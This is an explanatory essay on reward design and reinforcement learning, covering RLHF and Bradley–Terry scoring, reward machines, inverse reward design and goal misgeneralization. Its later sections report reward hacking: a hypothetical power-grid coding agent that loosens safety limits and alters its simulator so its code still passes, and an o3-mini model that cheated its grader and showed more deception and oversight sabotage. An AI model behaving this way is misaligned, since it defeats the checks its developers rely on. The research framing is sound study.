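Even goals that each have a perfectly good Markov reward may not have one in combination. Suppose two people own the robot. One wants it to deliver parcels, values a day of deliveries at 0.3 and discounts by 0.9 a day. The other wants it to drive around town carrying an advertisement, values a day of that at 0.5 and discounts by 0.5. The numbers come from Pitis, who used them for one person torn between work and play. Adding the owners' values gives:

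| Plan | Combined value on the first day |
|---|---|
| Advertise every day | 1.00 |
| Deliver every day | 3.00 |
| Advertise once, then deliver | 3.20 |
| Advertise twice, then deliver | 3.18 |

The best plan is to advertise today and deliver from tomorrow. But if the robot recalculates the values tomorrow, it gets the same table and puts off the deliveries again. It ends up advertising every day, which is the worst of the four plans.

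Pitis proves that this problem is general. Suppose that each owner's preferences and the joint preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and dynamic consistency, and that the joint preferences rank two plans equally whenever both owners do. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the joint value must then be a weighted sum of the owners' values. If two plans starting tomorrow differ in value only for the patient owner, the difference today is 0.9 times the difference tomorrow, so the joint discount must be 0.9. If they differ only for the impatient owner, the joint discount must be 0.5, so no single joint discount works in both cases.

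We can solve this by letting the weights change. Each owner starts with a weight of 1, and every day we multiply it by that owner's discount. On the second day the weights are 0.9 and 0.5, so delivering is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and advertising 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the robot keeps to the plan. After three days, the weights are 0.729 and 0.125. The reward for a day of advertising therefore depends on how much time has passed. To keep track of this, the robot has to remember one extra number for each objective, not the whole history.

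It's less clear that the result is fair. After ten days the patient owner's weight is more than 350 times the other's. The impatient owner would have agreed to this on the first day, when she cared little about day eleven, but on day eleven she will want another advertisement. Pitis acknowledges that dynamic consistency makes the first day's preferences binding for ever. He suggests resetting the weights every so often, or letting the influence of past days fade. This sacrifices some consistency but takes little value from the first day's plan, because one day of advertising and thirty of deliveries are worth about 3.09, more than delivering every day for ever. The method also leaves the joint discount undetermined, which Pitis regards as a question about values that can't be answered by mathematics alone.

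### Reward machines

Elapsed time and the morning's route are both small pieces of memory. A *reward machine*, which Rodrigo Toro Icarte and others introduced in 2018, supplies such memory systematically. It has a few internal states, moves between them when certain events occur, and gives a reward for each move.

A standard test task is set in an office laid out as a 12-by-9 grid. The agent earns a reward of 1 for going to a coffee machine and then to the office. Its position alone doesn't determine the reward, because reaching the office counts only if the agent has already been to the coffee machine. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) follows an agent through the task in four moves.

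| Move | Event | Reward machine's state afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Reaches the coffee machine | Has coffee | 0 |
| Right | None | Has coffee | 0 |
| Down | None | Has coffee | 0 |
| Down | Reaches the office | Finished | 1 |

An agent that went straight to the office would have left the machine in its starting state, "no coffee yet", and received no reward. If we treat the agent's position and the machine's state together as one state, the reward is Markov again and ordinary learning algorithms work.

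The 108 positions become 216 states, since the agent can be in each with or without coffee. A task with four stages in a fixed order needs four times as many states as positions. If the agent can do the stages in any order, the task needs fifteen times as many, because each position is paired with each set of stages the agent could have completed before finishing.

An agent that knows the reward machine can use each move to update its estimates for every machine state at once, so the extra states don't have to require proportionally more experience. For example, when the agent takes a step without coffee, it also learns what the same step would be worth with coffee.

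All this assumes that the agent detects events reliably. Suppose its coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, both when there is a coffee machine and when there isn't. Two of the 108 squares have a coffee machine. If the agent is equally likely to be on any square, the ratio of true detections to false alarms is 2 × 0.99 to 106 × 0.01, or 1.98 to 1.06, so a detection is correct only about 65% of the time. The agent can no longer treat the reward machine's state as known and has to keep a probability for each possible state.

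Parac and colleagues built a system that learns the reward machine from such unreliable detections. It generates several possible versions of what happened in each run, then searches for a simple machine that fits most of them, giving less weight to the doubtful ones. When a new run doesn't fit the machine, the system learns another. In their tests it did about as well as methods given a handwritten machine, and better than a neural network that had to learn its own summary of the history. But it needs to be told, without error, when a run has ended and whether it succeeded. They suggest a human supervisor could do this, which would add human work to every training run.

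Rewards can be noisy too. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025), a longer version of a 2022 conference paper, uses the example of an agent that must find equipment, dig up gold or platinum and take it to market, where prices vary. A method that expects fixed rewards treats each new price as evidence of a different task, so it either finds no reward machine that fits or learns an enormous one. In a stochastic reward machine, each move gives a random reward from a fixed distribution. The paper's algorithm doesn't need to learn the whole distribution, because only the average matters for finding the best policy. Relying on the average is safe only if the rewards already reflect the owner's attitude to risk.

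The agent must also be given a limit on the size of the noise in advance, and the noise must not hide real differences. If one outcome gives a reward between 0.1 and 0.2 and another gives a reward between 0 and 1, a reward of 0.15 could come from either, and the algorithm may merge them even though their averages are 0.15 and 0.5. In two case studies, Corazza and colleagues found that their method did better than earlier methods and than averaging out the noise.

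### Applying utility after the rewards

A reward machine lets rewards depend on past events but still sums them. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) proposes keeping the rewards simple and changing what is done with their totals. The environment sends a vector of rewards, and the user's utility function turns the totals into a single number. With one reward and a utility equal to its total, this is ordinary reinforcement learning.

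Applying the utility function before averaging can give a different result from applying it afterwards. Suppose the robot can deliver 10 parcels a day north of the river or 10 south of it, and the owner's utility is the smaller of the two totals. If the robot tosses a coin each morning to choose a side, it averages 5 parcels a day on each. Applying the utility to these averages gives 5. Applying it to each day and then averaging gives 0, because each day one side gets nothing. Vamplew and colleagues recommend the first calculation when the user cares about averages over many runs and the second when each run matters. Only the second is an expected utility over histories, because the first ranks the coin toss above both of its possible outcomes, which an expected utility cannot do.

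The main attraction is that the designer can put off the hardest judgements. In one of the paper's examples, a mining company can carry on as usual or gamble on a big find, at the risk of breaching its contracts. A breach carries a known penalty and an unknown cost h to the company's reputation. Suppose the usual work earns 100 for certain, and the gamble is equally likely to earn 300 or to earn 20 with a penalty of 50. The gamble is then worth

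½ × 300 + ½ × (20 − 50 − h) = 135 − h/2,

which is more than 100 if h is below 70. The managers don't have to put an exact figure on their reputation, only to decide whether it is worth more or less than 70. An agent can learn policies for many values of h at the same time, sharing its experience among them, and let the managers choose after seeing what each policy does. Berger's company, which could not put a number on its prestige, would have found this useful.

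Vamplew and colleagues offer this as a research proposal and report no experiments. They acknowledge that when the utility function is nonlinear, the agent may need to carry its past rewards in the state, as the courier does with its running total. Tracking several totals requires many more states than tracking one. With separate 30-day totals for north and south, and up to 10 parcels a day on each side, each process state could become 301², or about 90,000, states. Potential-based shaping can also fail, because the nonlinear utility function transforms the added rewards along with the real ones. Vamplew and colleagues suggest treating the shaping rewards as a separate objective, which can then be left out of the utility function.

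## Rewards learned from human comparisons or computed by checkers, 2017–2026

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) replaced the written reward function with one learned from human comparisons. Most people can tell which of two backflips is better, though few could write a reward function for one. Contractors watched pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game and chose the one they preferred. A neural network learned from these choices to score each step so that preferred clips tended to have higher totals, and the agent used the scores as rewards. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback. Contractors could also say that they were unable to compare two clips. The program left those pairs out of the training data, but the learned reward still ranks them.

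### From comparisons to a policy

Developers of language models use the same method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt. Each pair in a ranking counts as one comparison. OpenAI used these comparisons to train a *reward model*, a language model altered to output a single number, r(x, y), for an answer y to a prompt x.

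The number comes from the *Bradley–Terry model* of 1952. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, the model gives each item a hidden strength, and people's choices are a noisy reflection of these strengths. An answer's chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths. If the strength is e^r, then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

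and r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two answers. Training minimises the average of

−ln σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)).

If the winner's score is 1 higher than the loser's, this loss is 0.31. If it is 1 lower, the loss is 1.31.

The developer then trains the language model itself, now called the policy π, to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

Here π_ref is the *reference model*, usually the language model as it was before this stage. The second term, averaged over the policy's answers, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is 0 when the policy and the reference model behave identically and grows as they become more different. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used the same penalty to keep the policy from becoming too different from the reference model. The penalty helps because the reward model is most reliable on answers like those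 people have compared.

We can work out where this training would end if it succeeded completely. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so r − β ln(π/π_ref) must be the same for every answer to a prompt. Therefore

π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β).

If the reference model gives all answers equal probability, this is the Boltzmann policy that Pitis derived from axioms.

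### Whether the score is a utility

Suppose raters prefer a good answer to a fair one 73% of the time, and a fair answer to a poor one 95% of the time. If the poor answer's score is set to 0, the fair answer scores about 3, since ln(0.95/0.05) is about 3, and the good answer scores about 4, since ln(0.73/0.27) is about 1. Suppose also that the language model can either give a fair answer for certain or attempt a more ambitious one that is equally likely to be good or poor. The attempt has an expected score of 2, so, leaving the penalty aside, training favours the fair answer. It would favour the attempt only if the chance of a good answer were above 75%, although nobody asked the raters about that gamble.

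The reward gap between the poor and fair answers is three times the gap between the fair and good ones because raters noticed the first difference more reliably, but a difference can be easy to notice without being important. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that correcting an obvious spelling mistake and correcting dangerous medical advice could both win nearly every comparison, so Bradley–Terry would treat them as equally large improvements. If, in our example, the fair answer corrected only the poor one's spelling while the good answer also corrected a drug dose that few raters check, a developer who understood this would take the gamble.

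The gaps also depend on what we assume about people's errors. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which limits any clip's chance of winning to 95%. Under this assumption, a win rate of 94% implies a gap of about 4.5, compared with 2.8 under the plain formula, and a win rate of 95% implies an infinite gap.

There is a case in which the scores would be utilities. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, set out the standard assumption behind the formula. A rater has a utility u for each answer, adds random noise to each, and picks the answer with the higher total. With noise of a particular shape and size τ, the probability of preferring y to y′ is

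σ((u(y) − u(y′)) / τ).

If u also represents the rater's choices between gambles, and τ is the same for every comparison, the scores are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities divided by τ. Comparisons between answers, with no gambles involved, cannot confirm either condition.

### Comparing one prompt with another

People compare answers to the same prompt, so adding 50 to the score of every answer to one prompt would not change any predicted choice. This is harmless because the language model does not choose its prompts, just as adding a function of the state is harmless in a single decision.

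Whitfill and Slocum make the parallel exact. They treat prompts as Anscombe and Aumann's states, and a language model as an act that gives a lottery over answers in each state. If a developer's preferences between whole language models satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the developer ranks them by

Σ over x Σ over y of π(y | x) × r(x, y),

where r is unique up to a separate shift for each prompt and one positive scale shared by all prompts. The shared scale is a problem for reward models. If raters are careful about cookery questions and careless about medical ones, τ is larger for medicine, and the scores will understate medical improvements. *ResponseRank* (2025) raises a similar problem with subject areas. If people never compare answers from different areas, the data provide no basis for comparing utilities between them.

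Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no algorithm can always find the developer's favourite model from a record of which answers won. Suppose model 1 corrects a dangerous medical answer and model 2 improves the style of an essay. Two developers may agree about which answer to each prompt is better but disagree about which improvement matters more. Their comparisons are identical, so the algorithm must choose the same model for both, even though they prefer different ones. The proof assumes error-free comparisons. When people do make errors, Bradley–Terry uses how often each answer wins to estimate how much better one is than the other. But most datasets contain only one comparison of each pair, so the reward model has to estimate the win rate by generalising across similar answers.

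As a remedy, they asked raters how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other, for more than 25,000 pairs. In one pair, the worse answer was only the error message "#NAME?", and the rater's adjusted figure was 6.34. In another, both answers correctly explained the term "nuclear family", and the figure was 0.13.

In a test with two models that differed on only three prompts, training on the payments selected the rater's preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on comparisons alone. In a larger test, the win rate against GPT-4 on a standard benchmark rose from 3.8% to 5.9%, although the model did worse where answers differed mainly in style. The first test is better evidence because people were asked directly which model they preferred. However, the payments were hypothetical, and the method assumes that utility is linear in money. As future work, Whitfill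 and Slocum suggest inferring ratings from choices between lotteries, which is von Neumann and Morgenstern's original method.

### How the scale changes the policy

Doubling a utility function changes no choices, but doubling a reward model's scores changes how often the trained model gives each answer. This happens because β, the weight on the penalty for departing from the reference model, stays the same, so the penalty matters less relative to the scores. Suppose the reference model gives good, fair and poor answers with probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%, and β is 1.

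| | Good | Fair | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Best policy with scores 2, 1.5, 0 | 37% | 56% | 7% |
| Best policy with scores 4, 3, 0 | 51% | 47% | 1% |
| Best policy with scores 8, 6, 0 | 75% | 25% | Below 0.1% |

All three sets of scores would represent the same preferences between lotteries. The noise in the raters' choices determines which set we get. If the raters become twice as consistent, τ halves, the scores double, and the policy moves further from the reference model, even though nobody's values have changed.

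*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* rescales the scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the reference model's answers. This makes β comparable between training runs, but it does not determine how far the policy should move from the reference model. A penalty subtracted from a utility has to be in units of utility, as with the courier's broken promise, and there is no obvious way to convert a difference from the reference model into those units. Developers therefore usually try several values of β and compare the results.

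### Transforming the score

If the score is not a utility, a developer can transform it before maximising it. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) consider two answers, one that would beat a standard answer 99% of the time and one that would beat it 99.9% of the time. Their scores differ by about 2.3, so with β = 1 the best policy multiplies the odds of the second answer against the first by 10, although a person would barely notice the difference if the standard answer was already good.

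Wang and colleagues begin with a different goal. Call an answer "good enough" if a rater would prefer it to the standard answer. The policy should then produce what the reference model would produce if we kept only the answers that were good enough. This requires multiplying each answer's probability by its chance of being good enough. The best policy multiplies by e^(u/β), so with β = 1 the right quantity to maximise is the logarithm of that chance,

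u(x, y) = ln σ(r(x, y) − r(x, standard answer)).

The two very good answers now differ by a factor of only 1.01. Subtracting the standard answer's score also removes each prompt's arbitrary shift, which would otherwise affect a curved function.

If the fair answer is the standard, the scores of 4, 3 and 0 become about −0.31, −0.69 and −3.05. The gamble now has to offer an 86% chance of a good answer, up from 75%, to be better than a certain fair answer. The transformation makes the model more cautious because the developer, not the raters, decided that being good enough is what counts. A developer who wanted occasional brilliant answers would choose a different transformation.

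The same reasoning gives a way to combine several scores. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of being helpful enough and a 90% chance of being harmless enough, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw scores have the same total. If the two judgements are independent, an answer's transformed scores add up to the logarithm of its chance of passing both. That chance is 81% for the first answer and about 45% for the second, so the first is better.

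In experiments with small language models, Wang and colleagues found that transformed scores gave higher win rates than raw ones at every distance from the reference model. Policies trained on transformed scores also relied less on tricks that raise the score, such as formatting answers as lists or telling people to consult a professional. Other language models judged the answers, so we can be less confident that people would have agreed.

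### When the raters disagree

The contractors who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference labels are not ground truth in the way mathematical labels are, because they depend on instructions, culture and time pressure, and reasonable people may disagree. The usual reward model fits one score to all the comparisons pooled together.

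Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If every pair is compared equally often, B wins 70% of its comparisons, A 60% and C 20%. At the best Bradley–Terry fit, each answer's predicted wins equal its actual wins, so the scores rank the answers in this order. Ranking by average win rate is the *Borda count*, an old voting rule, as Dong and colleagues note, citing earlier work. B gets the highest score even though most raters prefer A. Without C, A would have won. The majority could also make A win by pretending to prefer C to B, which would reduce B's win rate to 40%.

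Averaging choices also discards how strongly people feel. Suppose nine-tenths of raters slightly prefer an answer with a joke, by 0.5 on a shared utility scale, and one-tenth find the joke offensive and dislike it by 10. The answer with the joke wins about 56% of comparisons and gets the higher score, but its average utility is 0.55 lower. This calculation compares different people's utilities, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't justify. Fitting a single score also requires weighing people against one another. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the fitted score as a hidden social welfare function.

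Modelling raters better may require more than pairwise comparisons. If answers A and B each win half the time, every rater may be undecided, or half the raters may always prefer A and the other half always prefer B. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result that pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify the types of rater, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary.

A popular alternative, *direct preference optimisation*, has no separate reward model. It replaces the score in the Bradley–Terry formula with β ln(π/π_ref) and fits the policy directly to the comparisons. The *Survey* points out that the method does not solve the aggregation problem, because it still has no theory of whose preferences count.

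### Richer representations and cycles

Sometimes no scores fit the raters' combined preferences. Suppose three raters rank the answers, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each rater can have a utility function, but two-thirds of them prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. To match these figures, A's score would have to exceed B's by ln 2, B's would have to exceed C's by the same amount, and so would C's over A's. This is impossible because the three differences must add up to 0, and these add up to 3 ln 2.

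Dong and colleagues study how such cycles interact with the reward model's *representation*, the features of an answer that its score can depend on. If the features cannot distinguish A from C, both get the same score, and the raters' preference between them has no effect. The paper splits the model's excess loss, a measure of how far its predictions are from the raters' actual percentages, into two parts. *Embedding loss* comes from treating different answers as the same, and *agreement cost* comes from percentages that no single score can reproduce.

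In the example, the best fit predicts 50% for every pair, with an excess loss of about 0.057 per comparison, whether or not the features distinguish A from C. This loss is all embedding loss if they don't, and all agreement cost if they distinguish all three answers. More generally, Dong and colleagues prove lower bounds on the two parts of the loss, and these bounds move in opposite directions as the representation gets richer. They also show that training the representation and the score together is not guaranteed to find the best balance.

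In their experiments on synthetic data and people's preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total loss was often lowest for a representation of intermediate size. A richer representation can produce any scores that a coarser one can, so its best possible fit is at least as good. Any increase in loss from adding features must therefore come from the fitting procedure or from limits on the scores it may use. The firmer conclusion is that extra features cannot remove a real cycle among the raters. A coarse representation can hide such a cycle without resolving the disagreement behind it.

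### Automatic checkers

For mathematics and programming, developers now often replace the reward model with an automatic checker. The checker compares a final answer with the correct answer, or runs a program against tests, and typically gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. As with wins and losses in chess, maximising the expected reward then maximises the chance of a pass, which is the right goal for a developer who cares only about passing.

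A pass is usually only evidence of what the developer wants. Suppose a language model can write either a general program, which has an 80% chance of being correct and passes the tests only if it is, or a program tailored to the tests, which has a 95% chance of passing but only a 10% chance of being correct. The tailored program has the higher expected reward, but the general program has the higher expected utility if a correct program is worth 1 and an incorrect one 0. Checking only the final answer to a mathematics problem has the same weakness if the developer wants a valid proof.

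Adding a third consequence also causes trouble, as draws did in chess. If a checker fails both a wrong answer and "I don't know", the model maximizes its expected reward by guessing, even when it has only a 10% chance of being right. But if a right answer is worth 1 to the user, no answer 0 and a wrong answer −1, the model should guess only when its chance of being right is above one half. Partial credit also requires care. If the reward is the number of tests passed out of ten, a program that is certain to pass nine has a higher expected reward than one with an 85% chance of passing all ten and a 15% chance of passing none. A customer who can use only a program that passes every test would prefer the second.

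When a checker gives a reward of 1 for passing answers and 0 for failing ones, and training subtracts β times the KL divergence from a reference model, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of passing by e^(1/β). The relative probabilities of different passing answers stay the same. Training on a checker therefore doesn't favor a clear proof over an obscure one if both pass.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine a coding agent that manages the software for a power grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and alters the simulator so its code still passes. The designer could forbid both tricks after discovering them, but Marklund and colleagues argue there are too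 many possible tricks to list in advance.

### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, proposes that an agent treat the reward it is given as a clue to what the designer wants. Suppose a courier robot's owner writes a reward of 10 for a delivery and −1 for each minute on the road, and tests it only in summer. In winter, one route takes 5 minutes and crosses ice, while another takes 9 minutes and doesn't. The written reward gives 5 for the icy route and 1 for the other, so a robot that takes it literally crosses the ice.

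Inverse reward design assumes that a designer tends to write rewards that produced good behaviour in the situations she had in mind. By Bayes's rule,

P(true reward | written reward) is proportional to P(true reward) × P(written reward | true reward).

The last factor grows exponentially with the true reward the robot would have earned in the tests by following the written reward. Suppose the true penalty for crossing ice is equally likely to be 0 or 20. The summer tests had no ice, so writing either penalty would have produced the same behaviour, and leaving ice out of the written reward is no evidence that it is harmless. The icy route then has an expected reward of ½ × 5 + ½ × (−15) = −5, and the robot takes the longer one.

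If the tests had included these two routes, a written cost of 0 for ice would have sent the robot across it. An owner who minded ice would rarely have written that cost, so the robot could infer that the ice was harmless. The same written reward can therefore justify different behaviour, depending on where the owner tested it.

The original experiments used grid worlds in which lava appeared only after the designer had written the reward. The agents avoided the lava because they planned cautiously, giving weight to plausible rewards under which crossing it would be bad. The method needs a prior under which ice or lava might matter, and a reasonable model of how designers write rewards. A very cautious agent might also refuse to go anywhere new.

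### The information needed for a safe objective

Marklund and colleagues study an agent that knows exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected reward. They call a reward *consequentialist* if it depends only on the outcome, which makes it a utility function over consequences. An outcome can be a whole history of observations, so a reward model that scores histories also counts. The agent's reward is an imperfect substitute for the designer's true reward, which lies between −1 and 1 for each outcome.

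The paper defines catastrophe using two benchmarks. The first is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained network will probably fall over and do little harm. The second is the best expected true reward from an agent that knows the environment but maximises a reward function chosen without such information. Such an agent could rearrange the world very effectively for an arbitrary purpose. The paper is about cases where the second benchmark is near 0 and the first is much higher. Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold T between the two.

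The main theorem gives the least information about the true reward that the substitute must contain for the agent's expected performance to reach T. In bits, it is

(1/p) × [T log₂(T/ε) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − ε))].

Here ε is the second benchmark plus half the standard deviation of the true reward at that benchmark. For each outcome, we take the highest probability with which the agent could bring it about and average this over the possible environments. The largest of these averages is p. The part in square brackets reflects how hard it is to identify a safe outcome. The factor 1/p accounts for the possibility that the agent can't reach that outcome, so the reward has to identify many alternatives.

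If T is 0.5, ε is 0.001 and p is one in a million, the substitute needs about 4 million bits. InstructGPT's reward model learned from rankings for 33,000 prompts, with at most nine answers each, which could carry at most about 610,000 bits. But under the theorem the information can come from any source, including what a reward model learned about people's wishes from ordinary text, so this comparison doesn't settle whether such a model has enough. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest the substitute would need millions or billions of terabytes. The estimate depends on values of ε and p that nobody has measured.

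The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, and that knowing which outcomes are attainable gives no information about which are good. The first assumption is very strong, because it means that an agent that learned a blackout on Monday is bad could not infer anything about a blackout on Tuesday.

A second theorem allows groups of outcomes to share the same reward, and p is then the chance of reaching a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. That seems doubtful for a broad group such as "the power stays on", which a capable agent could reach in almost any environment. If p were close to 1, the requirement in our example would fall to about 4 bits. So how alarming the result is depends on how well values generalise from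 one outcome to another, which the paper largely leaves to future work.

A third theorem supports limiting how strongly the agent optimises. It adds a Kullback–Leibler penalty for moving away from the best uninformed policies, much like the penalty for moving away from a reference model. Suppose some of those policies can turn out better than others. Then, for any positive amount of information, some substitute reward containing no more than that amount, combined with some penalty strength, lets the agent beat the first benchmark. The theorem doesn't show how to find the reward or the penalty strength.

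All three results assume that the designer fixes the reward before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent could instead keep learning what the designer wants while it works. Christiano and colleagues had already collected new comparisons throughout training and reported that this stopped the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

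## What trained systems do when reward and intended result differ, 2016–2026

An agent that exploits a weakness in its reward, as some of Christiano and colleagues' agents did, may or may not be pursuing reward. Suppose the courier's owner trains a robot with a reward of 10 for every delivery its scanner registers. In training, the robot can scan parcels only at customers' doors, all of which happen to be blue. The trained robot drives to a blue door, hands over the parcel and scans it. We can't tell from this whether it pursues reward, blue doors or parcels in customers' hands, because all three occur together in training. To find out, the owner has to stop training and change the circumstances so that they no longer do.

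| If the robot pursues | A scan in the depot now counts | The scanner stops working | The customer moves to a house with a green door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | It scans in the depot | It stops delivering | It delivers to the green door |
| Blue doors | It drives to the blue door | It drives to the blue door | It drives to the old house |
| Parcels reaching customers | It delivers to the blue door | It delivers to the blue door | It delivers to the green door |

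Each test leaves two of the three robots looking the same, so one experiment can't settle the matter.

### Turner's argument

The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that people far too readily expect trained agents to be *reward optimizers*. He uses this term for an agent that reliably prefers reward without the finished task to the finished task without reward. AIXI, the idealised agent that plans to maximise reward, is one by construction. Turner's claim is about agents shaped by training, chiefly by *policy-gradient* methods, which make actions more likely when they lead to more reward. On his account, a reward changes the agent's network so that it takes certain kinds of action more often in certain kinds of situation, and this process need not make the agent care about reward.

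A small calculation shows why. Suppose an honest delivery earns 7 on average, a scan in the depot earns 10, and the robot scans in the depot with probability p. Its expected reward is 7 + 3p. If a single adjustable number z sets this probability through p = σ(z), the function in the Bradley–Terry formula, then policy-gradient training raises z at a rate proportional to

3p(1 − p).

This is 0.75 at p = ½ and about 0.003 at p = 0.001. If the robot never scans in the depot, it is 0, so the extra reward has no effect. AIXI could predict the reward of 10 from its model of the world without first scanning there.

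Turner disputes the common reply that training selects agents for getting reward and so should produce agents that want reward. He points out that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, and people did not come to care mainly about that. Selection for reward also selects for whatever goes along with it, which in our example includes driving to blue doors. He adds that a robot that already cares about deliveries has a reason to leave the depot scan alone if it foresees that the reward would turn it into a robot that no longer delivers. The evolution example refutes the general inference from selection to aims, but one case doesn't establish how often selection for reward would produce reward optimizers.

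Turner also argues that a reward function is better understood as a schedule for teaching than as a kind of utility function. His best example is shaping rewards, which the designer doesn't value for their own sake. This view is compatible with the earlier theorems, which establish which policies a reward ranks highest, but not that training will find one of them or that a policy that did well in training will do well elsewhere.

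### Why reward might become the aim

*When is reward ever the optimization target* reports a reply from the writer Gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Value iteration is an obvious candidate, since the policy it produces will seek out a very large reward however far away it is. Turner accepts this but objects that the guarantees don't apply to real agents, because an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. His objection is strong against a robot that learns only by trial, but weaker against one that plans with a learned model of its surroundings, because that robot can foresee a reward it has never received.

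Varied training is another reason a model might learn to think about reward. A language model may train on mathematics, programming and essays, and a grader's approval may be the only thing that accompanies reward in all of them. In his essay, Turner accepts that a broad curriculum could reinforce thinking about reward in this way, but he points out that it reinforces doing the tasks just as much.

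In 2022 he assumed that an agent would know nothing about reward early in training, when its values were forming. In a later reply on his website, TurnTrout, he writes that language models have already learned about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen reward-seeking thoughts they already have. They may also imitate a stereotype, learned from text, that clever AIs seek reward. He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did, but still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously.

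### A boat and a coin

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known early example, an agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The designers wanted the boat to finish the race quickly. The agent also earned a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the course, so its best strategy was to circle for ever, hitting the same blocks (DeepMind, 2020). Net Literacy (2020), summarising OpenAI's post, says that the agent beat humans by 20% without finishing the race.

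The boat clearly did what its reward function rewarded rather than what its designers wanted. But hitting blocks and earning reward always went together, so we can't tell which of the two it pursued.

In the video game CoinRun, agents trained with the right reward function still went wrong. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents that started at the left of each level and earned a reward of 10 for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agents still dodged obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, where it had been during training.

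Success rates alone can be misleading here, since an agent may hit the coin by accident while running past. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

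Langosco and colleagues also examined their agent's two learned parts. The critic estimated how much reward was still to come, and the actor chose the moves. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. When the experimenters made the end wall passable, the critic gave its highest values just before the wall, so an actor that followed it would have stopped there. Instead, the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got that far. The critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to go right, so the agent as a whole pursued no single goal.

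Sometimes the training doesn't determine which behaviour would be a mistake. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Another agent was rewarded during training for opening chests with keys, in mazes that had twice as many chests as keys. When later placed in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

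Langosco and colleagues proposed a test of whether a run is better explained by an agent seeking some goal or by one following an arbitrary rule. In a small grid, a policy that kept returning to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-seeking. A policy that had memorised one path, and could not find its way anywhere else, had a probability of about 0.07. The method requires a list of possible goals, which is easy to write for a grid but very hard for a language model.

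More varied training largely corrected the CoinRun agents' behaviour. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved their behaviour at test. In the replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough. The CoinRun results refute the idea that a trained agent must pursue its reward, but they also show that training can stop an agent from pursuing something that only correlates with the reward, if the two differ often enough during training. These agents learned from the pixels of a game and had no general knowledge about rewards, so their behaviour is weak evidence about models that have learned about rewards from text.

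### Language models and their graders

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a version of OpenAI's o3-mini trained on programming problems with a grader that did not detect one way of passing the tests without solving the problem. By the end of training, the model cheated about 80% of the time. Deception involving its tools and sabotage of oversight also became more common during training, but both became less common in a baseline model.

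Turner's account easily explains the 80%. The model sometimes cheated and received reward for it, which made cheating more likely, as with the depot scan once p is above 0. The other changes are more surprising because they involve behavior other than passing tests. They suggest that training strengthened something broader that went along with cheating. But the evidence comes from one pair of models, and the measurements don't show what that broader thing is.

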